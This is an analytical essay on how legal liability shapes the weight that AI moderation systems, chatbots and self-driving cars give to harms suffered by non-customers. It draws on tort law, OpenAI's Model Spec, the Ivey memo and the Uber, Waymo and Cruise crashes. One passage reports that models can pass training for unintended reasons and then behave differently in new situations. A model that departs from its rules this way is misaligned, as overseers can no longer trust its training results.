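Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal statute, can defeat an otherwise strong claim. According to Choi, it bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a platform, the person accused can sue the user, who may have no money, but cannot sue the platform as its publisher. The duty factor for a barred claim is zero, so the expected payment is also zero.

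Users cannot bring these claims either, but they can at least leave the platform, while the person accused may never have had an account.

Section 230 probably does not protect developers from claims over what their AI systems write, because the system rather than a third party produced the words. Choi adds that a growing number of courts have allowed claims about platform design, such as addictive features, and the rulings on ranking algorithms are part of the dispute over such claims.

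### Proving the case

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not only that the developer was careless and its system caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix the model or not release it. Weil argues that this will often be impossible because nobody can trace how a large model arrived at a particular output.

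Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates how flexible courts are. When a ship's captain refused to search for a crew member who had fallen overboard, nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, since the crew had last seen him more than five hours before noticing he was gone. The court still awarded full damages. Judges also relaxed the rules for people with asbestos-related cancer, who could rarely prove whose product had made them ill. So 0.5 may be too low for this stage when a developer has been plainly careless.

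However, he expects victims to have trouble finding expert witnesses. Many independent specialists used to work for the big AI companies and may still own shares in them, and testing organisations depend on the same companies for access to models.

The standard of proof can also make a developer pay too little or too much. Choi notes that a plaintiff must show that her claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. Suppose 100 people suffer the same kind of injury and a system caused 40 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which. Each victim's claim is 40 percent likely to be true, so if courts apply the standard strictly, all 100 lose and the developer pays nothing. If the system caused 60 of the injuries, all 100 win, and the developer pays for 40 injuries it did not cause.

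Under strict product liability, the victim has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. One common test is whether the product was less safe than a consumer would expect. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by the victim of a criminal who had turned fertilizer into a weapon, because she could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Someone who appears in a fake sexual image could face the same problem, since the image generator did what its user expected. Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason to prefer negligence, which covers anyone the developer could foresee hurting. Although *Elmore* gave bystanders the right to sue, the consumer-expectations test still judges safety by what the customer expects.

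### Setting the damages

A person with a physical injury can recover medical bills and lost wages, so the damages depend partly on the victim's income. If two cyclists suffer the same injury and each misses a year of work, a developer owes $180,000 more to the one who earns $200,000 a year than to the one who earns $20,000. Their injuries matter equally under the standard of equal moral weight, but a company trying to minimize its payouts would have more reason to protect the richer cyclist.

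Deaths can produce an even larger shortfall. A person killed at 40 who earned 60,000 dollars a year would have earned another 1.5 million dollars by 65, about a tenth of the 14.2 million dollars at which the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life. Juries can add money for pain and suffering, but if an award covered only lost wages, the damages factor would be about 0.1 instead of 0.6.

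### Developers that cannot pay

The 0.9 in the last row of the table is reasonable for a single injury, because most large AI developers can pay a million dollars. It is far too high for a catastrophe, because a large enough harm would make even the richest developer judgment-proof, like the user with little money in Hay and Spier's analysis.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth 5 billion dollars whose model might cause 200 billion dollars of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows what each would cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars, if every victim wins and the developer can lose no more than it owns.

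| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to developer | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. The developer's exposure weight is 5 divided by 200, or 0.025, even though no victim has failed to prove their case.

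Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer may owe nothing. His own figures only partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $50 million and end the risk of liability, while the basic programme would have an expected total cost of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one, because $60 million is less than the $200 million the comprehensive programme would cost.

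He also warns that a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

### Punitive damages

Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, could in theory make up for the claims that fail. In the opening example, a victim who wins receives 600,000 dollars, but only 15 percent of victims win. For the developer's expected payment to equal the harm, the award would have to be about 7.4 million dollars, including 6.8 million in punitive damages. Each winner would in effect be collecting for the victims who never traced their injury or could not prove their case. An award that large would also encourage more victims to sue, and the more of them succeeded, the smaller the award would need to be.

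US courts do not normally award punitive damages on this basis. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan quotes, reserves them for outrageous conduct, meaning conduct that shows an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others." A developer whose ordinary carelessness causes harms that are hard to trace will therefore pay no multiple, even though its exposure weight may be the lowest of all. If a reckless developer injures someone in public view, it may pay a large multiple, even though the victim would probably have won compensation anyway. Punitive damages also give companies more reason not to look for dangers, because evidence that a company knew about a danger makes these damages more likely.

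### When exposure is too high

Strangers have some advantages in court. Unlike a pedestrian, a customer may have accepted terms of service that limit damages or send disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury. But the California Supreme Court observed in *Elmore* that sellers cannot use contract terms to escape strict liability for defects, so a waiver matters more for other kinds of claim.

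Lawsuits also cost the developer money when it wins. In the opening example, 30 percent of harms lead to a claim that reaches the stage of proof. If each of those claims costs 200,000 dollars to defend, the developer's expected cost per harm rises by 60,000 dollars, and the exposure weight rises from 0.08 to 0.14.

A company may even pay when it has done nothing wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) describes a motorcyclist who hit a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco in 2017. The police report blamed him alone, but he sued, and General Motors settled on terms that his lawyer called satisfactory. The amount is secret and may have been small. Still, Marchant and Bazzi doubt that he would have sued over an ordinary car.

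They expect companies to face many such claims, because a self-driving car can detect things that a human driver would miss. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed an unlit road at night. A human driver would probably have hit her too, but the car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had switched off automatic braking. After almost any crash, lawyers can argue that a machine with such good sensors should have avoided it. Self-driving cars could therefore reduce crashes while increasing what their makers pay.

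Marchant and Bazzi also predict that juries will be harsh on unfamiliar AI technology and will award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than in past car cases. They base this on psychology and earlier lawsuits rather than a count of verdicts, though the later Benavides verdict against Tesla is consistent with it. If they are right, a dramatic death can have an exposure weight well above 1 while thousands of less visible harms have weights near zero. A company that responded to these incentives would spend too much on preventing accidents that shock juries and too little on preventing other harms.

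Marchant and Bazzi list a manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis among the things that turn jurors against the company. A memo that compares the price of a safety feature with the value of the lives it would save shows that the company knew people might die and went ahead. Jurors may be just as angry if the company counted every life in full and the feature was a poor use of money. A rival that never did the calculation has no such memo to be used against it in court, even if its product is more dangerous. Companies therefore have a legal reason not to write down how much a stranger's injury counts, but engineers who build a planner with an explicit cost function have to put a number on it.

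## How a company's exposure reaches a system's objective

An engineer can set the weight an AI system gives to harms to non-customers without knowing what a court would award for them. The company's lawyers do know, and their advice can influence the system through the people who write its rules, label its training examples and approve its release. Liability can therefore affect what the system does even if none of these people thinks about it.

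A website might use a program to remove posts that are likely to be false accusations. The people who write and read the posts are its customers, but the person accused may never have used the site.

### From legal advice to a finished program

A company's lawyers first tell its policy staff which posts could cost the company money. If film studios can sue over pirated films but people accused in posts cannot, the advice will mostly concern films. The staff may then write ten pages of rules on piracy and one vague line on accusations. Those rules would already protect film studios better than the accused, even though nobody has decided that the accused matter less.

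According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's legal staff comment on the Model Spec, as do communications staff, researchers, engineers and safety staff, and anyone at the company can propose a change. We don't know how often the legal staff's comments change a rule.

The rules then become instructions for raters, who mark example posts as harmful or harmless. For a chatbot, raters often compare two answers instead, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. OpenAI planned to use the first draft of its rules, published in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for these raters.

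When raters label training data, they can miss harm to a stranger because they cannot see it. A rater who reads a post saying that a named baker steals from the till cannot check whether it is true. If raters are told to mark unclear posts as harmless, they will label many false accusations harmless, and the program trained on those labels will learn to leave such posts up. Similarly, a rater can see whether a chatbot's answer helps the user but may not notice how it would affect somebody outside the conversation.

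Next, engineers turn the labels into an objective. During training, a loss function penalises the program for wrong predictions, and the engineers can make one kind of error count more than the other. The trained program gives each post a probability of being harmful, and the site removes posts whose probability exceeds a set threshold. Equal penalties and a threshold of 0.5 are common defaults. An engineer who keeps them treats a ruined reputation as no worse than a wrongly deleted post, probably without meaning to. Rare harms are also easy to miss in an overall accuracy score. If one post in a thousand is a false accusation, a program that never removes anything is 99.9 percent accurate.

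Finally, the company tests the program and decides which errors are bad enough to stop a release. Authors complain when the site deletes their posts, so that error is easy to count. Someone falsely accused in a post may not know it exists, or may have no account to report it from. The company can therefore release a new version that leaves up more false accusations, while holding back one that annoys authors.

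With its March 2026 account, OpenAI released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. These tests will miss a harm that the rules don't mention, although OpenAI also uses more targeted ones. Monitoring can catch some errors after release. In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. So a company can withdraw a product improvement for safety reasons, at least when it has a flag for the problem. The notes do not specify whom the flagged content might have hurt.

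### When a program should act

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose the program gives a post a probability $p$ of being harmful. Removing a harmless post is a false positive, with cost $C_{FP}$, and leaving up a harmful one is a false negative, with cost $C_{FN}$. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the post has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it up has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The site should remove the post when leaving it up costs more:

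$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

In this example, deleting a harmless post does 1 unit of harm to its author and readers, and leaving up a false accusation does 4 units of harm to the accused. The table compares the threshold set by counting both harms in full with the thresholds two companies would choose if they considered only their own costs.

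| Whose costs count | False positive | False negative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| A platform immune from suits over posts | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A firm liable only for what it leaves up | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The platform that is immune from liability loses business when it annoys authors, but leaving up a false accusation brings it only a little bad publicity. So it would leave up a post that is 70 percent likely to be a false accusation, even though leaving it up does 2.8 units of expected harm, compared with 0.3 for removing it.

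The firm that is liable only for posts it leaves up makes the opposite mistake. It pays almost nothing for deleting harmless posts, so it would remove a post that is 85 percent likely to be harmless. This gives too little protection to the post's author, who is a customer. The accused person's exposure weight is 0.9 divided by 4, or about 0.23, but the author's is only 0.1. A non-customer can therefore get too much protection even from a company that pays for less than a quarter of the harm it does to them.

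The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A company that paid for a tenth of each harm would face costs of 0.1 and 0.4 and would choose 0.20, the same threshold as if it paid in full. But it would still spend too little on making the program more accurate, because preventing 1,000 dollars of harm would save it only 100 dollars.

Engineers can put the same costs into the loss function instead. Suppose they make the penalty for missing a harmful post four times as large as the penalty for flagging a harmless one. With the usual loss function, a well-trained program's score $q$ is then no longer the probability $p$ itself:

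$$q = \frac{4p}{4p + (1-p)}$$

A post with a 20 percent chance of being harmful now scores 0.5, so the default threshold gives the right decision. But if another team doesn't know about the extra penalty and also lowers the threshold to 0.20, the company will count the stranger's harm twice, and the site will remove any post with more than about a 6 percent chance of being harmful.

An outsider who knows the threshold can use the formula to work out how the system weighs the two kinds of error. A threshold of 0.80 implies that a missed harm counts for a quarter as much as a wrongful removal. This inference holds only if the program's probabilities are accurate and somebody chose the threshold deliberately. The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car's braking decision when a person might step into the road. A law that assigns fault to the pedestrian would lower the company's cost when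 the car fails to brake for someone who does step out.

### What OpenAI's rules reveal

The October 2025 Model Spec lists three goals: letting developers and users do more with OpenAI's models, preventing serious harm, and maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The 2024 draft included a precursor to the licence goal, "Reflect well on OpenAI", alongside considering harms to the general public. OpenAI's March 2026 post summarising the three goals included maintaining its licence to operate but did not mention legal or reputational harm.

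OpenAI explains that these goals should help settle how to apply the rules when the rules are ambiguous. They are not direct instructions to the model, and a separate rule forbids it to pursue revenue for the company as a goal of its own. The model's instructions therefore probably contain no term representing OpenAI's legal costs. If those costs matter, it is through the rules the staff choose and how people interpret unclear ones.

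OpenAI's rules give mixed evidence. In the October 2025 version, neither users nor developers can override the rules that protect copyright and private information. Copyright holders often sue, so a company worried about lawsuits would want a firm rule there. But an equally firm rule forbids helping users manipulate people with tailored political messages, and a voter who received such a message would have little chance of winning damages. Fear of bad publicity or concern for voters could explain that rule. OpenAI also told its models to prefer actions that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users".

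OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The values describe how the models should behave, so they don't show how much the company's own exposure influenced the rules.

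Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old overall, but noted two changes that matter for strangers. OpenAI's account of the purpose of its firmest rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and compliance with the law. OpenAI also moved the rule about side effects, which mentioned non-users in the 2025 version, down to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets both changes, but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus model that the second would make no practical difference, given what users could already do. We would expect the first change if legal exposure were shaping the rules, though laws and privacy rules protect strangers too.

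Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules of this kind. That approach may be less likely to leave out a stranger just because no rule covers them. It also makes the company's decisions harder for outsiders to check.

A model may not follow even a rule that clearly protects strangers. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. One cause it gave is that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

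### The Ivey memo

General Motors provides an older and more explicit example of a company putting a price on deaths. In June 1973 Edward Ivey, a young engineer in its Oldsmobile division, wrote a short memo on fires caused by leaking fuel. Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo* reproduces his arithmetic. He assumed that at most 500 people a year died in GM cars in crashes with such fires, that each death had a value of 200,000 dollars, and that 41 million GM cars were on the road:

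$$\frac{500 \times 200{,}000}{41{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.40 \text{ dollars per car}$$

He then estimated that 55 of the deaths happened in cars of the current model year, of which GM built about 5 million. On that basis, preventing every fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car.

Both results cover only one year, although a safer fuel system would protect people for as long as the car stayed on the road. Ivey's figures imply 100 million dollars' worth of deaths a year. Spread over 5 million new cars a year, that comes to 20 dollars per car over its lifetime, before any discount for the many deaths that would happen years later. At the trial over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, according to FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires*, witnesses put the cost of a safer design at 8.59 dollars per car. That looks too expensive compared with 2.20 dollars but not compared with 20, so the choice of which years to count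 could have reversed the conclusion.

The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer’s Memo Returns to Haunt GM* reports that the 200,000 dollars Ivey assigned to each death in his memo came from a government study. He applied that value in full to every death, whether or not anyone sued, so he was not estimating what GM would pay in court. He recommended nothing, and he warned that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life". The memo is still often taken as proof that GM let people burn because paying their families was cheaper.

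Notes by GM's lawyers are better evidence of what the memo was for. In 1981 Ivey told them he remembered writing it for Oldsmobile's management, to see how much the division could spend on fuel systems. He later testified at least 20 times and could not recall why he had written it or who had read it. A lawyer for GM called the memo meaningless and Ivey's earlier answers speculation. Judges kept the memo out of trials until a Florida court admitted it, along with the lawyers' notes, in a case about a 13-year-old boy who had died of burns. The jury awarded $33 million. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in the Malibu. The award was later reduced, and GM appealed. The notes make it likely that managers wanted the calculation, but they do not show that anyone rejected a safer design because of it.

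Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces a comparison from a similar Ford memo of $137 million in costs with $49.5 million in benefits, again at $200,000 per death. The calculation concerned a federal rollover test, so it does not show how Ford chose the design of a particular car.

Ivey's memo is also weak evidence about harms to strangers, because he counted only deaths inside GM's own cars, and those victims were mostly GM's customers or their passengers. He left out survivors with burns, like the six people in the Malibu, and anyone who burned to death in the other car. He may have lacked the figures, but his calculation gave no extra value to a fuel system that protected people in the other car.

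## Automated vehicles: passengers and people outside the car

Edward Ivey's memo on fuel fires counted only people who died inside GM's cars. The software in a self-driving car also has to take into account people outside the car, because it decides many times a second how close to pass a cyclist or how hard to brake for a pedestrian. Some developers have published the rules they use for these decisions, and investigators and courts have uncovered other rules after serious crashes.

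### Cars that never cause a crash

In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli driving-technology company, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. Under RSS, a car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must give way to anyone already in its path even if it has the right of way, take care where it cannot see, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

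Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is designed to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. It cannot keep the car out of every crash, because a car with traffic on every side cannot stop a neighbouring car from swerving into it, and could rule out such situations only by staying parked. RSS is also not designed to minimise harm, and it has no term that adds up injuries. It divides situations into safe and dangerous ones and specifies what each road user must do when a situation becomes dangerous.

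The best-known part is a formula for following another car. A rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and a front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, while the rear car keeps accelerating at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for a response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

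or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the rear car needs half a second to respond. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time and then brakes at 5, while the front car brakes at 8. The gap in metres is

$$10 + 0.25 + 44.1 - 25 = 29.35$$

If the front car could brake at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car would need a gap of 34.35 metres, so a gap of 29.35 metres might not prevent a crash. Assuming that every front car can stop instantly would raise the gap to 54.35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to choose the numbers. The choice of braking assumptions therefore determines the trade-off between safety and speed.

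Whether a car is responsible for hitting a pedestrian depends largely on who has priority. On a typical residential street, cars must yield to pedestrians. But if a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, and it is not responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop. It may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dart into the road.

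This can have the odd result that a faster car is not responsible for a collision when a slower one would be. Suppose a car holds its speed for half a second before braking at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15 metres to stop from 36 km/h and 26.2 metres from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light 20 metres ahead, the slower car can stop in time and would be responsible under RSS if it didn't. The faster car would hit her at about 28 km/h despite braking, but it would not be responsible, because she entered the road inside its safe distance. A company that cared only about avoiding responsibility would have no reason to make its cars slow down when somebody at the kerb looked ready to step out.

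RSS allows the car to slow down even when its rules don't require it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend the rules for extreme cases, and a separate program handles ordinary driving within them. But the rules are modelled on negligence law and have the same gap, giving no weight to the harm that remains once the car has met the standard of care.

Engineers have also objected that the formula for following distance misses some crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies such cases and proposes a formula that covers them. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the rear car brakes at 10 after half a second. The rear car stops in a shorter distance, so the original formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by 1.25 metres before it has slowed to the front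 car's speed, so it crashes if the gap was smaller than that. One of the three researchers worked at Intel, which was testing RSS with Mobileye.

They also point out that nobody knows how well the car in front can brake, which depends on its tyres and even on the strength of the driver's leg. A following distance that was safe on an icy hill would be so long on a dry road that few people would want the car. They propose dividing driving conditions into small categories and proving the car safe within each one. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which conditions it is in.

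Later papers have strengthened the mathematics behind RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the rule for following another car prevents collisions under its assumptions. *Vision Zero* (2019) offers a guarantee of safety when all road users comply with the rules. A drunk pedestrian or a distracted cyclist may not comply, and that is when they most need the car to be careful.

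### Planners that share out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk each candidate path poses to every road user, including the people in the car. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not age or sex. It treats pedestrians and cyclists separately because they have no car around them.

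The planner adds the cost of risk to the costs of discomfort and delay. The risk cost combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $J_B$ | Average risk across all road users |
| $J_E$ | Average difference in risk between any two road users |
| $J_M$ | The worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| $J_R$ | Risk to people who are themselves partly responsible for it |

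Each $w$ is a weight. Suppose the planner has two paths past a cyclist, and we leave out the last two terms. On the close path, the passenger's risk is 1 and the cyclist's is 6, in millionths. On the wide path, which takes the car nearer to oncoming traffic, each has a risk of 4. A selfish planner would choose the close path because the passenger is safer there. So would a planner that minimised total risk, which is 7 on the close path and 8 on the wide one. With equal weights, Geisslinger and colleagues' terms add up to $3.5 + 5 = 8.5$ on the close path and $4 + 0 = 4$ on the wide path. Their planner minimises this sum, so it takes the wide path.

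In this example the planner gives the cyclist more protection than equal moral weight requires, since the close path does less total expected harm. People who think passengers should not be made safer at a cyclist's expense will prefer the wide path. The selfish planner's reasoning is wrong on both views, even though that planner happens to choose the close path.

The responsibility term reduces the weight given to people who create the danger, such as a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule, but never to zero. Drivers of heavy vehicles also get slightly less weight, since they bring more danger to the road than cyclists do. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind the cyclist as long as that is safe.

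In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one and with one that ignored risk. In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner exposed the people in the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, total harm to people outside the car was lower than with the selfish planner, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same, perhaps because there were few crashes to count. The other road users in the simulation never reacted to the car, so the researchers had to leave the responsibility term out of the test.

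*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises recent planners for calculating risk only from the automated vehicle's own perspective. When a planner in the study could switch to other road users' perspectives, the calculated risks generally differed. A path that lowers the risk calculated from the car's perspective may raise the risk to someone else.

In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser recommend that programs which learn from rewards include a safety cost in the reward, "such as liability cost arising from legal constraints." If engineers followed this advice, harms that the law discounts would also count for less in how the car drives.

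That is a proposal, not a description of what companies do. Di and colleagues also describe a program by Waymo researchers that learned to imitate human drivers and then received a direct penalty for unsafe behaviour. This reduced failures by more than 38 percent in the most difficult scenes. A program like this can pass cyclists too closely even without a term for court costs, because it imitates human drivers who do so.

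### What passengers want

Geisslinger and colleagues think developers have a reason to build selfish planners, because passengers want cars that protect them. Their evidence is a set of surveys reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016). In every survey, people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. But they were much less keen to buy such a car, especially when they imagined family members riding in it. They also disapproved of a law requiring cars to behave this way, and said it would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car.

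These answers help explain why the Mercedes-Benz executive implied in 2016 that the company's cars would put occupants first, and why the company took it back within days. Buyers may prefer such a car, but the public, which includes those buyers, condemns it. In terms of exposure weights, $b_g$ is low for pedestrians, and $r_g$ is high when somebody says openly that pedestrians matter less. A company could satisfy both buyers and the public by building a car that puts occupants first and not talking about it.

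However, the surveys were about a hypothetical emergency in which somebody had to die. Such emergencies are rare, and a buyer who would not sacrifice her child may still accept a ten-second wait behind a cyclist. Driving speed is a better test of how much customers' wishes influence developers, because passengers notice it on every trip.

In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their Full Self-Driving software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It did this only at junctions where every driver has to stop, and only when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The software therefore took account of the outsiders it detected, but it endangered anyone it missed in order to save the customer a second or two. Tesla removed the feature with a software update after discussions with the federal road safety regulator, and said it knew of no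 crashes caused by the feature.

In October 2025 Tesla added a driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its existing "Hurry" profile. The regulator contacted the company for more information. These profiles show that customers' impatience affects how the cars drive. They don't prove that Tesla gives people outside the car less weight than passengers, because a faster car is more dangerous for both, although only the passengers choose the risk and get there sooner.

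### Uber's crash in Tempe

The safety board's investigation of Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows in unusual detail how Uber's test software treated a pedestrian. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

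The board also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing. The engineers left such people out without needing to decide that they mattered less, and the car did not predict what the woman would do.

The program detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before the car could brake hard, because false alarms had made its cars brake violently. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the program was designed to sound an alarm for the operator and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to make the impact less severe.

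The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour and hit Herzberg at about 39. By a rough calculation, if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the program recognised the danger, it would have slowed to about 15 miles per hour by the time it reached her. She might have survived that, or had time to get out of the way.

The delay works like the threshold in a program that removes posts, reducing false positives but increasing false negatives. Sudden braking mostly bothers the people in the car, while failing to brake mostly hurts the person in front of it. But this doesn't prove that Uber was favouring customers, because the test car carried no passengers except the operator, needless braking can also cause a crash with the car behind, and Uber was relying on the operator to intervene. She was looking away from the road, and the board put her inattention first among the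 causes and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing cause.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings. By then it had faced the settlement, a federal investigation, a ban on testing in Arizona and bad publicity worldwide. The changes therefore fit the theory that exposure to such consequences affects design, but they also fit the simpler explanation that engineers fix a fault after it has killed someone.

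### Waymo's crash record

Waymo carries passengers without a human driver, and on far more roads than Uber's test cars did. The company announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes its claim of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

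Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the reductions were larger for pedestrians and cyclists. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers found that, over 56.7 million miles, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark for the same areas, and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. The study has no matching figure for Waymo's customers alone because it sorted crashes by type instead of by victim, and a crash between two cars can hurt a Waymo passenger, somebody in the other car, or both.

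Insurance claims come closer to measuring what harm costs the company. In a study released in December 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with those against human drivers. Waymo had 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury (two, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance) and 88 percent fewer for property damage. These figures show how often people sought compensation from Waymo, so they leave out injured people who never filed a claim. They also do not separate pedestrians from people in other cars.

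Waymo helped write all of these studies, so it had a hand in choosing the human benchmark. That choice matters because people don't report many minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own, and its cars avoid some roads and weather. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. It examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

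Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated cars than for human drivers. This is a reason to doubt the exact percentages. Only a very large error would reverse a threefold difference, but a modest one could change how pedestrians compare with other groups.

Totals can also mislead in the other direction. Enrico (2026) writes in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that its crash rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

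### What Cruise disclosed

Reports like these are only useful if companies report honestly. Cruise failed to do so after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The car stopped after hitting her, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb with her still underneath. Pulling over keeps traffic moving after a minor collision, but here it made a serious injury worse.

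Cruise's first public account described the collision and how the car braked, but left out the dragging. Staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They played a video of the accident without pointing it out, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

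California suspended the company's permits that month. Cruise later paid about $112,000 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The total was about $2.1 million, roughly a fifth of the reported settlement with the pedestrian. Losing the right to operate in California cost the company far more.

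Exposure therefore gave Cruise a strong reason to avoid injuring pedestrians but, once the injury had happened, also a reason to hide the worst part of it. A regulator that increases the penalty for injuries without improving its own access to the cars' data may get less honest reports.

### Benavides v. Tesla

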